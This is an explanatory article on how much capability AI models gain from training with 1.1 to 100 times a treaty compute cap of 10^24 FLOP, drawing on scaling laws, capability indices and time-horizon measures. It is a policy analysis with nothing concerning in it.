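# How much capability extra training compute buys, and what that means for a treaty cap

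## Compute caps and the question of small violations

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to produce an AI model. Models trained with more compute are usually more capable, and since 2023 governments have used it to decide which models deserve scrutiny. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 also sets a compute threshold. Developers who exceed these thresholds take on duties such as reporting and testing. Some proposals go further and would have states forbid any training run above a fixed amount of compute, a limit known as a cap.

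An example treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, sets a cap of 10^24 operations. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the reasons for that figure. Any state that signs such a treaty has to expect some cheating and some honest miscounting. A party that trains a model with 10% more compute than the cap allows, or with double the cap, has broken the rule, but it may not have gained anything worth worrying about. How much it gains affects how much inspection the treaty needs.

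### How training compute is counted

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one basic calculation, such as a multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares the number of FLOP used to train a model to the distance a car has travelled, and a chip's speed, in FLOP per second, to the car's speed. A cap on training compute limits the total number of FLOP, which can be the same for a small cluster of chips that runs for a year and a large one that runs for a month.

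For large language models a short formula gives a good approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments that make up its training text. *Estimation*, the documentation for the research institute Epoch AI's public database of AI models, explains where the 6 comes from. When the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, in which the computer works out how to adjust each parameter, and that takes about twice as much computation, another 4 FLOP. If the developer trains on the same text several times, its tokens are counted each time. In models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.

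OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, serves as an example. *Compute FLOPs*, an online reference page, puts it at 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

That estimate of 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 agrees with the 3 × 10^23 that Pistillo and colleagues cite. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is about 3.2 times as much. By the same formula, a developer at the cap could train a model with 20 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens. A violator using twice the cap could train the same model on twice as many tokens, or increase both parameters and tokens by about 40%, to 28 billion parameters and 11.8 trillion tokens.

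There is a second way to count, and it matters more to an inspector because it needs no access to the model. Multiply the number of chips by the running time, by each chip's peak speed, and by the share of that peak which the chips actually reach, typically 30 to 50% in large runs. Epoch AI works this through for ImageGPT, an image model that took OpenAI about 2,500 days of work on one type of Nvidia chip:

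2,500 chip-days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Outsiders with only public information cannot get much precision from either method. Epoch AI's 90% interval is a factor of three in each direction even for estimates it labels "Confident", and a factor of ten for the next grade down. With that much uncertainty, outsiders cannot tell a model trained at the cap from one trained at twice the cap. Inspectors with access to the chips should do better, but the treaty would first have to specify which runs count toward the total, since Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard.

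### Why cap compute when the fear is capability

MIRI would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can measure what a model can do until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. A developer has to plan the chips, time and budget for a run before it starts, so the compute is known in advance, and monitors can check the chips from outside. Pistillo and colleagues add that frontier training is so expensive that a compute threshold doesn't affect small companies and universities. That argument is stronger for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP than for one of 10^24, because MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs around a million dollars.

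Compute tracks capability reasonably well only while the training recipe (the algorithms, data and procedures) stays the same. MIRI cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and suspects that the recent pace is faster. At the threefold rate, a cap of 10^24 FLOP that took effect two years after it was drafted would permit models that would have needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of drafting. A delay in ratification could thus loosen the cap more than a good deal of cheating would. This is why MIRI pairs its cap with restrictions on research into better algorithms.

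How much a small excess matters also depends on what the threshold is for. Pistillo and colleagues want it to trigger closer examination of a model. Its exact position then matters little, because a model just above the line gets further tests and a model just below it is almost the same. MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP is a prohibition, so a run at 1.1 times the cap is a breach, even though AI models are not known to change in any particular way at that point. MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take, and it chose the figure as a cautious guess, well below the compute used for the models of the time. So there is no evidence that going 10% over the cap is dangerous, though runs under it have not all been proven safe either.

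A small excess in compute does not necessarily produce a small excess in capability, so the size of the effect has to be measured. Average error falls smoothly as compute grows, but Pistillo and colleagues point to occasional surprising leaps in what models can do.

### The compute ratio

Performance follows a power law in training compute, so the gain from extra compute depends more on the factor by which compute grows than on the number of FLOP added. The compute ratio, r, is one model's training compute divided by that of the model it is compared with. When the comparison is with a cap, r is the total compute used divided by the cap. A hidden addition equal to 10% of the cap gives r = 1.1, and one equal to 100% gives r = 2. To reach r = 10, a violator has to hide nine times the cap.

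How much an extra 10^24 FLOP matters depends on the model it is added to and the limit that applies. It doubles the compute of a model trained at the cap but adds only 1% to an older model that already took 10^26 FLOP. It is also ten times the 10^23 FLOP that MIRI would allow anyone to spend on post-training (further training of a finished base model), so spending it there would be a serious breach of that separate limit.

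Three comparisons are easy to run together in discussions of cheating.

The size of a breach is the ratio of the violator's training compute to the cap. Calculating this ratio doesn't require knowing what the model can do.

Comparing the violator with a rival who trains at the cap measures the violator's advantage. The number is the same as before, but it now assumes that the rival uses the whole allowance and that both sides have the same training recipe. If the rival trained with only half the cap, a violator at 1.5 times the cap would have three times the rival's compute. If the rival had the better recipe, the violator's lead could vanish.

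Dividing the violator's training compute by that of the best model from before the agreement usually gives a ratio far below 1. Under MIRI's proposal, people may keep using existing models, including those above the cap. MIRI puts DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in its data to pass 10^26. The last two columns below divide the violator's compute by these estimates.

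| Hidden addition, as a share of the cap | Total compute (FLOP) | r against the cap, or a rival at the cap | r against DeepSeek-R1 | r against Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1.1 | 0.28 | below 0.011 |
| 50% | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.5 | 0.38 | below 0.015 |
| 100% | 2 × 10^24 | 2 | 0.5 | below 0.02 |
| 900% | 10^25 | 10 | 2.5 | below 0.1 |

Even a developer that exceeds the cap tenfold uses less than a tenth of the compute used to train Grok-3. Unless its training methods are much better than xAI's were, its model will be weaker than one that every treaty party is already allowed to run. The last two columns need this qualification because raw FLOP counts don't reflect what developers have learned since early 2025.

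The purpose of the treaty determines which comparison matters most. MIRI distinguishes a cap meant to prevent superintelligence from one meant to keep anyone from surpassing the models that predate it. For the second purpose, a violation starts to matter when the violator's new model overtakes those older models. A state worried about its standing against a particular rival will look at the ratio to that rival's best model, whatever its age.

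### Four measures of a model

A compute ratio describes the compute used to train a model, not the capability that results. Researchers measure capability in several ways, and a violation can look large on one measure and negligible on another.

Loss is the average error a model makes when it predicts the next token of text it has not seen before. It is calculated as the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A p of one in ten contributes 2.3 and a p of one in five contributes 1.6, so a lower loss means better prediction. Loss responds to compute more smoothly than any other measure, which is why developers use it to forecast the results of large runs from small ones. But a loss figure has no practical meaning by itself. A fall from 2.00 to 1.95 raises the typical probability of the right token from 13.5% to 14.2%, which doesn't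 show whether the model has become better at writing malware.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, which developers have long used, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Benchmarks are closer to real ability than loss is, but each one is informative only over a limited range. If a model fails or solves nearly every task, its score is little help in comparing it with similar models. Epoch AI finds that models tend to solve nearly all of a benchmark's tasks within one to three years, though it can happen faster. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, scores 5% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and about a year later the best score was 100%.

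A capability index combines many benchmarks into one number per model. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a technique from educational testing that allows a comparison between students who sat different exams. The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and it chooses the values that best fit all known scores under the formula

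expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50% on it. The units are arbitrary, with Epoch AI fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. How much a five-point gain raises a model's score depends on the benchmark. Between ECI 140 and 145, the expected score rises from 39% to 49% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25% to 48% on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper one. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* gives that model a score of 152 and lists 173 as the best score as of autumn 2026. The index does not measure usefulness at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard for an employee.

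The time horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Hours are easier to grasp than index points, but METR is running out of tasks hard enough to test the best models. It raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026), and soon afterwards called the enlarged set nearly saturated (METR, 2026). METR publishes results for public models in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updates from time to time, but its capacity is limited, and some models are measured late or never. When the ECI was launched, Epoch AI observed that a five-point rise corresponded to about a doubling of the time horizon. By that rough conversion, one point would mean a time horizon about 15% longer (2^(1/5) ≈ 1.15).

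### What would count as a difference

With these measures, the question about small violations becomes whether training at 1.1, 1.5 or 2 times the cap produces a difference in capability that a rival would notice or have to act on.

A violation that raised a model's capability score by one point would be hard to detect, because the uncertainty in the scores is larger than that. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1 an index value of 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7, which is almost three points wide. The interval for the smaller o1-mini is five points wide.

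The gaps that rivals already tolerate are a useful guide to when a violation calls for action. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports general index scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A violator who gained two points would have a lead the size of Astra's over Fable 5.1. A lead that small doesn't show which model is better for a given job, since Fable 5.1 is three points ahead of Astra on software engineering. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a violator who gained that much would be a year ahead at the recent pace, which other parties could hardly ignore.

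## What fitted scaling laws predict for 2x, 10x and 100x compute

A scaling law is a formula that developers fit to the losses of small models to forecast the loss of a large run. It also gives a first estimate of what a violator would gain by exceeding a cap. That estimate is in units of loss, and predicting test scores from loss is less reliable than predicting loss itself.

### Two scaling laws

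The first widely used law for language models came from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss follows a power law in compute, provided that the developer divides the compute well between model size and data:

loss = (constant / compute)^0.050

Multiplying compute by r therefore multiplies loss by r^(−0.050), so loss falls by 3.4% for twice the compute, 10.9% for ten times and 20.6% for a hundred times. Kaplan and colleagues saw no levelling-off in their data but noted that it had to come eventually, because loss cannot reach zero.

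Kaplan's team also concluded that extra compute should go mostly into bigger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that this advice wasted compute. Kaplan's team had planned every run for the same length and used losses from partway through to judge shorter training. A model partway through a long run does worse than one whose run was planned to end at that point, so these losses made short training look less effective than it is.

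Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, matching each learning-rate schedule to the length of the run, and found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion as compute grows. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It took about as much compute as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

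Their formula for loss has three terms:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the loss added by limited model size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. Together they make up the reducible loss. Both laws are still reference points. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents Kaplan's law in its account of scaling, and most of the recent attempts to forecast test scores use the form of Hoffmann's formula.

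### The gain from exceeding a cap of 10^24 FLOP

To get from this formula to a compute ratio, suppose that a developer always picks the best N and D for its budget. Making the model 1% larger then means training on about 1% fewer tokens. The size penalty falls by a% of itself and the data penalty rises by b% of itself. At the best split these changes cancel, so the two penalties stay in a fixed proportion and shrink together as compute grows. That requires N^a and D^b to grow at the same rate. Since compute is 6 × N × D, it follows that N grows as compute^(b/(a+b)), and N^a as compute^(ab/(a+b)). So

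reducible loss ∝ compute^(−ab/(a+b))

Hoffmann's published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The exponent is then 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154.

At a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the best split by these constants is about 41 billion parameters and 4.0 trillion tokens. The size penalty is 0.100 and the data penalty 0.121, which gives a total loss of 1.69 + 0.221 = 1.911. Exceeding the cap changes only the 0.221:

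- Twice the cap: 0.221 × 2^(−0.154) = 0.199, so total loss is 1.889.
- Ten times the cap: 0.221 × 10^(−0.154) = 0.155, so total loss is 1.845.
- A hundred times the cap: 0.221 × 100^(−0.154) = 0.109, so total loss is 1.799.

With 2x, 10x and 100x the compute allowed by the cap, reducible loss falls by 10%, 30% and 51%. The typical probability that the model assigns to the right next token rises from 14.8% at the cap to 15.1%, 15.8% and 16.5%.

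As a share of total loss, the declines are 1.2%, 3.4% and 5.9% for 2x, 10x and 100x compute, about a third of what Kaplan's law predicts. Most of the difference arises because Kaplan's law has no floor. Under Hoffmann's constants, the two curves fall equally steeply near 2 × 10^20 FLOP, where reducible loss is about a third of the total. That is within the range of compute that Kaplan's team used to train models. At 10^24 FLOP the floor makes up 88% of the loss, so a formula without one overstates how much further the loss can fall.

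### How far the answer depends on the fit

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried and failed to reproduce Hoffmann's constants. Without the original data, they recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. The published constants fitted these points badly for two reasons. The first was rounding. Writing 0.28 for an exponent of 0.2849 inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The second, which Hoffmann's team later confirmed, was that the original fitting procedure stopped before finding the best values. This flaw also made the published error margins too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that justifying such narrow margins would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

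"Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt" reports a fit with E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. Under this fit, the optimal ratio is about 20 training tokens per parameter, which is the ratio Chinchilla used, while the original constants imply about 70. The compute exponent rises to 0.3478 × 0.3658 / 0.7136 = 0.178. Repeating the calculation at 10^24 FLOP gives a reducible loss of 0.143, and the results compare as follows.

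| Compute relative to the cap | Fall in reducible loss, Hoffmann | Total loss, Hoffmann | Fall in reducible loss, Besiroglu | Total loss, Besiroglu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.911 | – | 1.960 |
| 1.1 | 1.5% | 1.908 | 1.7% | 1.957 |
| 1.5 | 6% | 1.898 | 7% | 1.950 |
| 2 | 10% | 1.889 | 12% | 1.943 |
| 10 | 30% | 1.845 | 34% | 1.912 |
| 100 | 51% | 1.799 | 56% | 1.880 |

The two fits predict similar percentage reductions in the loss above the floor. The newer fit puts that floor higher, which leaves less loss to remove, so a violation lowers loss by about a quarter less in absolute terms. Doubling the compute lowers loss by 0.017 under the newer fit, compared with 0.022 under the older one.

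The fits agree much less well on the level of loss. They differ by 0.049 at the cap, more than twice the gain from doubling the compute. Even replacing Hoffmann's rounded constants with the unrounded ones lowers the loss at the cap from 1.911 to 1.900, half the gain from a doubling. An inspector therefore could not use either formula to infer a model's compute from its loss. Both formulas are also extrapolations at this scale. The largest of the nine fixed budgets at which Hoffmann's team compared models of different sizes was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a three-hundredth of the cap, and their only comparable runs at large scale were Chinchilla and Gopher.

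The table assumes that everyone splits compute between parameters and tokens in the best way, but a poor split can lose as much capability as a violation would gain. With the newer constants, Gopher's reducible loss is 0.182, of which 0.050 comes from its limited size and 0.132 from its limited data. A model with the best split would reach the same loss with about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, half of Gopher's training compute. A rival who followed Kaplan's advice could fall behind by the equivalent of a factor of two in compute even if everyone obeyed the cap.

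The split between parameters and tokens also affects what a violator gains from extra compute. Developers often train models that are small for their budget because small models are cheaper to run, as in the earlier example of 20 billion parameters and 8.3 trillion tokens at the cap. Under the newer constants, a violator who doubles the compute in that example lowers reducible loss by 5% if it adds only tokens and by 11% if it enlarges both the model and the data. Both figures hold only if the developer has enough fresh text, because the formula doesn't account for repeated data.

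### Why the same ratio buys less and less loss

Each doubling of compute removes the same share of the remaining reducible loss, so each doubling lowers loss by less than the one before. With Hoffmann's constants, doubling compute lowers loss by 0.045 at 10^22 FLOP, 0.022 at 10^24 and 0.011 at 10^26.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) bases an argument about AI competition on this. It compares a developer who spends $1,000 on training every year with a leading company that multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Each year, better hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms have the same effect as 2.8 times as much compute. The company's lead in loss widens at first and then narrows, even though its lead in spending keeps growing. According to the paper's formula, the lead in loss peaks after about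 3.3 years, when the company is spending about 70 times as much as the small developer (3.6^3.3). After that, the company's extra spending reduces its loss by less than the shared progress reduces the small developer's.

A treaty violator is in a weaker position than that company, because its compute ratio stays fixed while the company's grows. If both sides' algorithms improve at the rate Gundlach and colleagues assume, the violator's advantage in loss shrinks by about 15% a year (1 − 2.8^(−0.155), with their exponent). Restrictions on algorithmic research, such as those in MIRI's proposal, would slow this decline if they worked, so the violator would keep its advantage for longer.

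This matters only if loss measures something a rival cares about. Gundlach and colleagues argue that it does, partly by calculating how much human text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. At a 5% error rate, their formula gives 2.65 tokens divided by the difference in loss, so smaller differences require longer tests. A violator at twice the cap could be distinguished in about 120 tokens (2.65 / 0.022), and one at 1.1 times the cap in about 800. A real test would need more text than this to average out noise, because each model does better on some tokens and worse on others.

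A good objection to this whole argument is that a small drop in loss can bring a large gain in capability, and Gundlach and colleagues concede part of it. Only a small share of text involves arithmetic, so a model that learns the rules of arithmetic may lower its average loss by very little while gaining a useful skill. In competitive settings, a slightly stronger player may win most of the time. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* that small absolute differences in loss can mean large differences in usefulness among big models, so they compare losses as ratios.

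*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), written a year after the original paper by the same three researchers and two colleagues, qualifies the earlier conclusion. It shows that the gap must eventually close on any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers, but can persist or widen on measures without one. In the paper's example, two software engineers use AI agents. One has the agent work for a few hours at a time and wants fewer mistakes, so she notices less difference between expensive and cheap models as accuracy approaches 100%. The other wants to hand over ever longer tasks, and for him the larger model keeps its advantage.

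A simple calculation illustrates the second engineer's case. Suppose that a task consists of many steps, and that the model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step and never recovers from one. It then completes half of all tasks that are 69 steps long, since 0.99^69 = 0.5. If the error rate is proportional to reducible loss, as Fogelson and colleagues assume, doubling the compute cuts it from 1% to 0.9%, and the model completes half of all tasks that are 77 steps long. With 100 times the compute, that length rises to 140 steps. By this reasoning, a doubling lengthens the time horizon by about 11%, whether the starting point is an hour or a week. The assumption of independent steps is crude, and the calculation leaves out any training after the basic prediction stage, so 11% is only an illustration.

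As the cap rises, a violator that uses a fixed multiple of the capped compute has a shrinking lead when measured in loss, but the same percentage lead when measured in task length. Capability indices lie in between. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that such an index rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. If so, doubling compute adds the same number of points at any cap.

### From loss to test scores

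Forecasters usually predict a test score by first forecasting loss from compute and then estimating the score from loss. The second step can go wrong on multiple-choice tests. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and the most probable wrong answer 8%, while a larger model gives them 12% and 13%. The larger model is better at predicting the right answer, but it picks the wrong one.

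In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced this effect through five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question in ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, they measured how closely models' results tracked their training compute. The correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the result was the probability of the right answer, but for only 40% when it was that probability relative to the other options. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further. Forecasting a score would therefore also require forecasting how the probabilities of the wrong answers change.

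Careful test design removes part of the problem. Held and colleagues found that when models answer MMLU questions with a single letter, scale explains only 28% of the variation in their loss on the answers. Scoring each option's letter and full text together raised this to 61% while barely reducing accuracy. With this format, a curve fitted mainly to the team's own models also predicted the accuracy of other developers' models from those models' loss.

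A team at Apple dropped loss from the forecast altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted scores on twelve benchmarks directly to compute:

−ln(score) = K / compute^g

K and g differ from one benchmark to the next, and on multiple-choice tests a score of zero stands for random guessing. Fogelson and colleagues reach the same shape by theory. If a correct answer takes T correct tokens in a row, and each has probability e^(−reducible loss), the chance of getting them all right is e^(−T × reducible loss). On that reasoning g equals the exponent for loss, about 0.154, and the gain from extra compute depends on the score at the cap:

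| Score at the cap | 1.1 times the cap | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.3% | 12.6% | 19.9% | 32.1% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 53.6% | 61.5% | 71.1% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 91.0% | 92.9% | 94.9% |

These figures are derived, and a real benchmark could be steeper or flatter. They show why a violation is hard to detect with a test on which models already score near the maximum. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* gives a real example. Its 2025 analysis of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, finds that above 10^25 FLOP a tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two points. The fitted curve levels off near 95%, so much of that slowdown reflects the limits of the test. The difference between models is larger on longer tasks. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly gets five in a row right 59% of the time, while the model with a hundred times the compute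 does so 77% of the time.

The direct method forecasts better than the two-step method, whose average errors were about three times as large in the Apple team's comparison. But it is still too imprecise to forecast the effect of a small violation. When Krajewski and colleagues predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than any model in the fit, they missed by 2.0 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. In the table, doubling the compute adds between 1 and 4 points, and 10% more compute adds at most half a point.

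Forecasts of scores on tests that require written answers also work only over a limited range of compute. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used smaller models to predict how often a larger one would solve GSM8K problems. The forecasts became dependable only when the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the larger model's compute. If test scores at the cap behave similarly, legally trained models could be used to forecast the scores of a violator's model trained with 2 or 10 times the capped compute, but 100 times would be at the method's limit.

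All of these curves come from one training recipe. When the Apple team replaced its mixture of web pages, code and mathematics with web text alone, scores on general questions still rose smoothly with compute, but the models did no better than chance on code and mathematics, even at the largest budget of 6 × 10^21 FLOP.

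## Models of one family trained with different amounts of compute

AI developers often release a model in several sizes. Meta trained its Llama 2 models, which have between 7 and 70 billion parameters, on the same 2 trillion tokens, so the largest took ten times as much compute as the smallest. The training method stays the same across such a family while the compute changes, as it would if a developer exceeded a cap. The models' scores therefore show how much capability the extra compute added, and there is no need to forecast loss first.

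Comparisons between families are harder to interpret because the training recipes differ. Falcon-180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released in September 2023, was trained with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3-8B, released seven months later, used less than a fifth of that, yet Epoch AI gives it 116 points on the ECI and Falcon 112. In a large sample, though, differences in recipe usually make compute look more effective than it is, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes.

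### Capability and the logarithm of compute

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collects benchmark scores for 77 open models from 21 families, along with compute figures for most of them. The data illustrate the limited range of a single benchmark. The Pythia models were all trained on 300 billion tokens, and the largest took about 170 times as much compute as the smallest. Both score about 25% on MMLU, the same as guessing. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending for a short passage, the score rises from 27% to 70%.

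Ruan and his co-authors looked for weighted combinations of benchmarks that capture most of the variation between models. One combination, a kind of general ability score, accounts for nearly 80% of that variation. Within model families trained with a single recipe, the score rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, which explains more than 90% of the variation in the score (R² above 0.9). Each doubling of compute therefore adds roughly the same amount to the score. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, but the relationship is linear even in families trained mainly on code or on many languages.

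This result shows the shape of the relationship but doesn't give a size that a treaty negotiator could use, because the general score has no obvious link to the pace of AI progress or to the length of tasks a model can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides both links. It uses 1,324 scores to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Its formula, the same one the ECI uses, relates a model's expected score on a benchmark to the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty and slope.

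The fit would be equally good if every capability and difficulty rose by the same amount, so the scale needs a fixed point. Ho's team gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The fit uses no information about compute or release dates, so any relationship between capability and compute comes from the scores.

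For models that share a recipe, the team then fitted a straight line:

C = k × ln(F) + b

F is training compute in FLOP, and b reflects the quality of the recipe. The slope k is the rise in capability per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Two models from one family share the same b, so the difference in their capability is k × ln(r), where r is the ratio of their training compute, regardless of the absolute amounts.

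The slope was 0.18 for the original LLaMA models, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, the three families with enough data. The average was 0.168. When Ho's team ignored families and fitted one line to every model with a known compute figure, the slope was 0.22, about 30% higher than that average. The team expected such a bias because better recipes add to the apparent effect of compute.

### Converting compute ratios into capability

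With k = 0.168, doubling the compute raises capability by 0.168 × ln(2) = 0.116 units. The table below gives the increase for other compute ratios, calculated from the paper's published values. The ranges in parentheses show the results for k = 0.12 and k = 0.20.

| Compute ratio | Gain in index units | Approximate ECI points | Months of frontier progress, at 0.55 units a year | Months, at 0.689 units a year | Time horizon multiplied by |
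|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.016 (0.011–0.019) | 0.4 (0.3–0.5) | 0.35 (0.25–0.42) | 0.28 | 1.06 (1.04–1.07) |
| 1.5 | 0.068 (0.049–0.081) | 1.6 (1.2–1.9) | 1.5 (1.1–1.8) | 1.2 | 1.3 (1.2–1.35) |
| 2 | 0.12 (0.08–0.14) | 2.8 (2.0–3.3) | 2.5 (1.8–3.0) | 2.0 | 1.5 (1.4–1.7) |
| 10 | 0.39 (0.28–0.46) | 9 (7–11) | 8 (6–10) | 7 | 4 (3–5) |
| 100 | 0.77 (0.55–0.92) | 18 (13–22) | 17 (12–20) | 13 | 17 (8–30) |

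The figures in the ECI points column are converted from units using the two models that fix the index's scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.81 units and 130 points, and GPT-5 has 2.65 units and 150 points, so one unit equals about 20 / 0.84 = 23.8 points. The conversion is approximate because Epoch AI has since changed its fitting method and added data.

Dividing the capability gain by the yearly rise in the capability of the best models converts it into time. Ho and colleagues estimate that rise at 0.55 units, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. They also found a break in the trend in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. When progress is faster, the same capability gap amounts to less time. At the later pace, a violator with ten times the compute is about seven months ahead.

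These months measure progress at a frontier where developers were both increasing their compute and improving their recipes. Under a cap that holds, rivals could catch up only through better recipes. By Ho's central estimate, recipes alone add about 0.3 units a year. At that rate, a doubling of compute would be worth nearly five months.

The last column uses a link to METR's time horizons. Across the models that METR had measured, Ho's team found that

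time horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

and the formula explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Adding k × ln(r) to C multiplies the horizon by r^(3.69k), or r^0.62 at the average slope. A model that could complete one-hour tasks half the time would manage tasks of about an hour and a half with twice the compute and four hours with ten times.

By this estimate, 10% more compute adds as much capability as about eleven days of frontier progress. Doubling the compute adds slightly less than the 0.14 units gained between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which were released four months apart in 2025. Ten times the compute gives a little over a third of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and a hundred times gives about three quarters.

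A model that scores 50% on both WeirdML and ARC-AGI would be expected to reach about 51% on WeirdML and 52% on ARC-AGI with 10% more training compute. With twice the compute, it would reach about 56% and 64%, and with ten times the compute, about 68% and 87%. These estimates use Epoch AI's slopes of 0.08 per ECI point for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI.

### Rechecking the slope with newer scores

Epoch AI has since refitted the index with more data, so its current scores can be used to check k. The table below pairs those scores with training compute, which comes from Ruan's data or, for models missing there, is calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens. The last column gives a straight-line fit through each family.

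| Family | Training compute, smallest to largest (FLOP) | k in the 2025 paper | ECI points per doubling, from k | ECI points per doubling, from current scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 4.0 × 10^22 to 5.5 × 10^23 | 0.18 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Llama 2 | 8.4 × 10^22 to 8.4 × 10^23 | 0.20 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 7.2 × 10^23 to 3.6 × 10^25 | 0.12 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Based on current scores, the average gain is 3.3 points per doubling of compute and 11 points for ten times the compute, about a fifth more than in the conversion table. The difference is smaller when the gains are converted to months of frontier progress. They equal 2.8 and 9.4 months at the current pace of 14 points a year, compared with 2.5 and 8.4 months at the 0.55-unit pace.

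The individual scores are much less certain than the agreement between these averages suggests. Llama 2-7B scores 98, with a 90% interval from 89 to 105. The 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 scores a point below the 13-billion one, although it took about 2.6 times as much compute. A single pair of models can therefore be misleading even when one took well over twice as much compute as the other. Each of Ho's families has only four models, so one odd score can shift k noticeably.

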